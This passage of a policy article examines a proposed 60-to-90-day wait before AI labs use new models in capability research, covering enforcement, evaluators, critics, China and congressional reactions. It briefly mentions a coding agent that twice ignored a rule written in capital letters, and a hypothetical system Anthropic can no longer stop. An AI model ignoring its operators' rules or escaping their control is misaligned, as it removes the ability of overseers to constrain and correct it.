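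Another rule could let the company apply the results immediately to models it already runs, but not use them to train a more capable successor until the wait ended. Inspectors could check this from training records without guessing at motives. However, a useful safety fix might reach the successor up to 90 days late. If the company already planned to start training during the wait, it might do so without the fix, unless the rule delayed the training too.

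Customers raise a similar problem. Anthropic's promise covers only its own research, so if it released a model during the 14 days, another laboratory could apparently pay for access and use it in its own research at once. Amodei's wording for the law is broad enough to cover customers. But it would be harder to enforce on them than on a company's own researchers, because it would require finding out which of millions of users were building frontier models.

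### Checking a wait from outside

Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, argues that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company keeps its promise. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as capability research, but according to Tech Trenches, he doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model, or publish the record. The blog also quotes his warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

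Amodei meant that as an argument for a law, and it does not refute his proposal. But it is a good reason to give Anthropic little credit for the 14 days until someone independent has seen the logs. The company has already set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, so it could make this check fairly easy by blocking capability researchers' accounts from a new model until day 15 and letting an evaluator inspect the access records. A technical block would also be more reliable than an instruction. Tech Trenches mentions a coding agent that twice ignored a rule written in capital letters.

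Under the legal version, embedded evaluators could check compliance. They would need good access, and thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories have so far given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. But a waiting period requires less of evaluators than most other rules. They would have to see when training ended and which projects used the model, but usually not the secret methods that made it better. Nor would they have to judge whether the model was safe, which Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think nobody can yet do reliably.

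### Too short, or too strict

Many critics think that a wait would do too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines that six more generations of Claude lead to a system that Anthropic can no longer stop. Even if nothing improves during the waits, six waits of 14 days add only 84 days. By the same calculation, the legal version would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström also objects to Amodei's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same, arguing that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do.

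Lifland calls the longer wait a good first step but would make it even longer. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects that learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, whose bill would ban superintelligence, think slowing down is not enough. Sanders compared it to easing off the gas pedal on the way to a cliff, according to Common Dreams. Andrew Yoon of CivAI said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

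Yoon's objection fits the illustration. A laboratory that builds a generation in half a month and waits three months still grows fourfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for one that takes four months and never waits. People who think today's pace is too fast will want a wait long enough to push growth below today's pace. The agency's power to extend the wait is therefore at least as important as the initial 60 to 90 days, and Congress would have to decide what evidence the agency needs to extend it.

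Others would be content with that result. Ball signed an open letter on pacing earlier in 2026, and thezvi quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as saying that the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and leads to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". His objections to a ban on using AI to improve AI mostly don't apply to the wait, because it leaves older models available and, at least in Anthropic's version, exempts safety work. The wait would still keep engineers from using their best tool for up to three months at a time, even for routine work that nobody considers dangerous.

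### Rivals who don't wait

A law would make every leading American company wait, so none would lose much ground to another. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that the "defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk. The law would not bind Chinese companies, however, and Amodei accepted in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows.

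ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind the United States. If a waiting period delayed American companies by the three and a half to five months that Lifland estimates, and Chinese companies kept their present pace, the American lead would shrink by at least half. But Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they make some of their progress by learning from American models and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without that help. It concludes that limits on methods such as automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

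The wait itself might not reduce what Chinese companies can learn, since an American company could release a new model to the public while keeping it out of its own capability research. Amodei would combine the wait with tighter controls on chip exports, blocks on remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft. Qian doubts that these measures will settle the argument. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she found that people in Washington who want a larger lead before slowing down couldn't say how large it would have to be. This is another sorites-like series, because a slightly larger lead always looks safer. A government that means to slow down eventually would have to name a sufficient lead in advance.

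### Responses from laboratories and Congress

Leaders of other laboratories had reacted warmly to Amodei's September essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei had not yet proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, so none of them was endorsing one.

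On November 30, the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI published a statement signed by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Altman added on social media that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. Tech Trenches notes that the statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. In the statement, OpenAI agrees with Amodei about the danger but doesn't commit to waiting.

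In Congress, Casar answered the essay the same day by promoting his and Sanders's bill. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's speed limit has no bill text, sponsor or committee. It also compares the essay with a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic was promoting to congressional staff in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants states to be free to go further than federal law.

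Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, liked many of the essay's proposals but said Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He suggested that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic would have to support or oppose it publicly. Amodei has promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities.

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. Enacting a waiting period over a veto would take a two-thirds majority in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate on AI safety.
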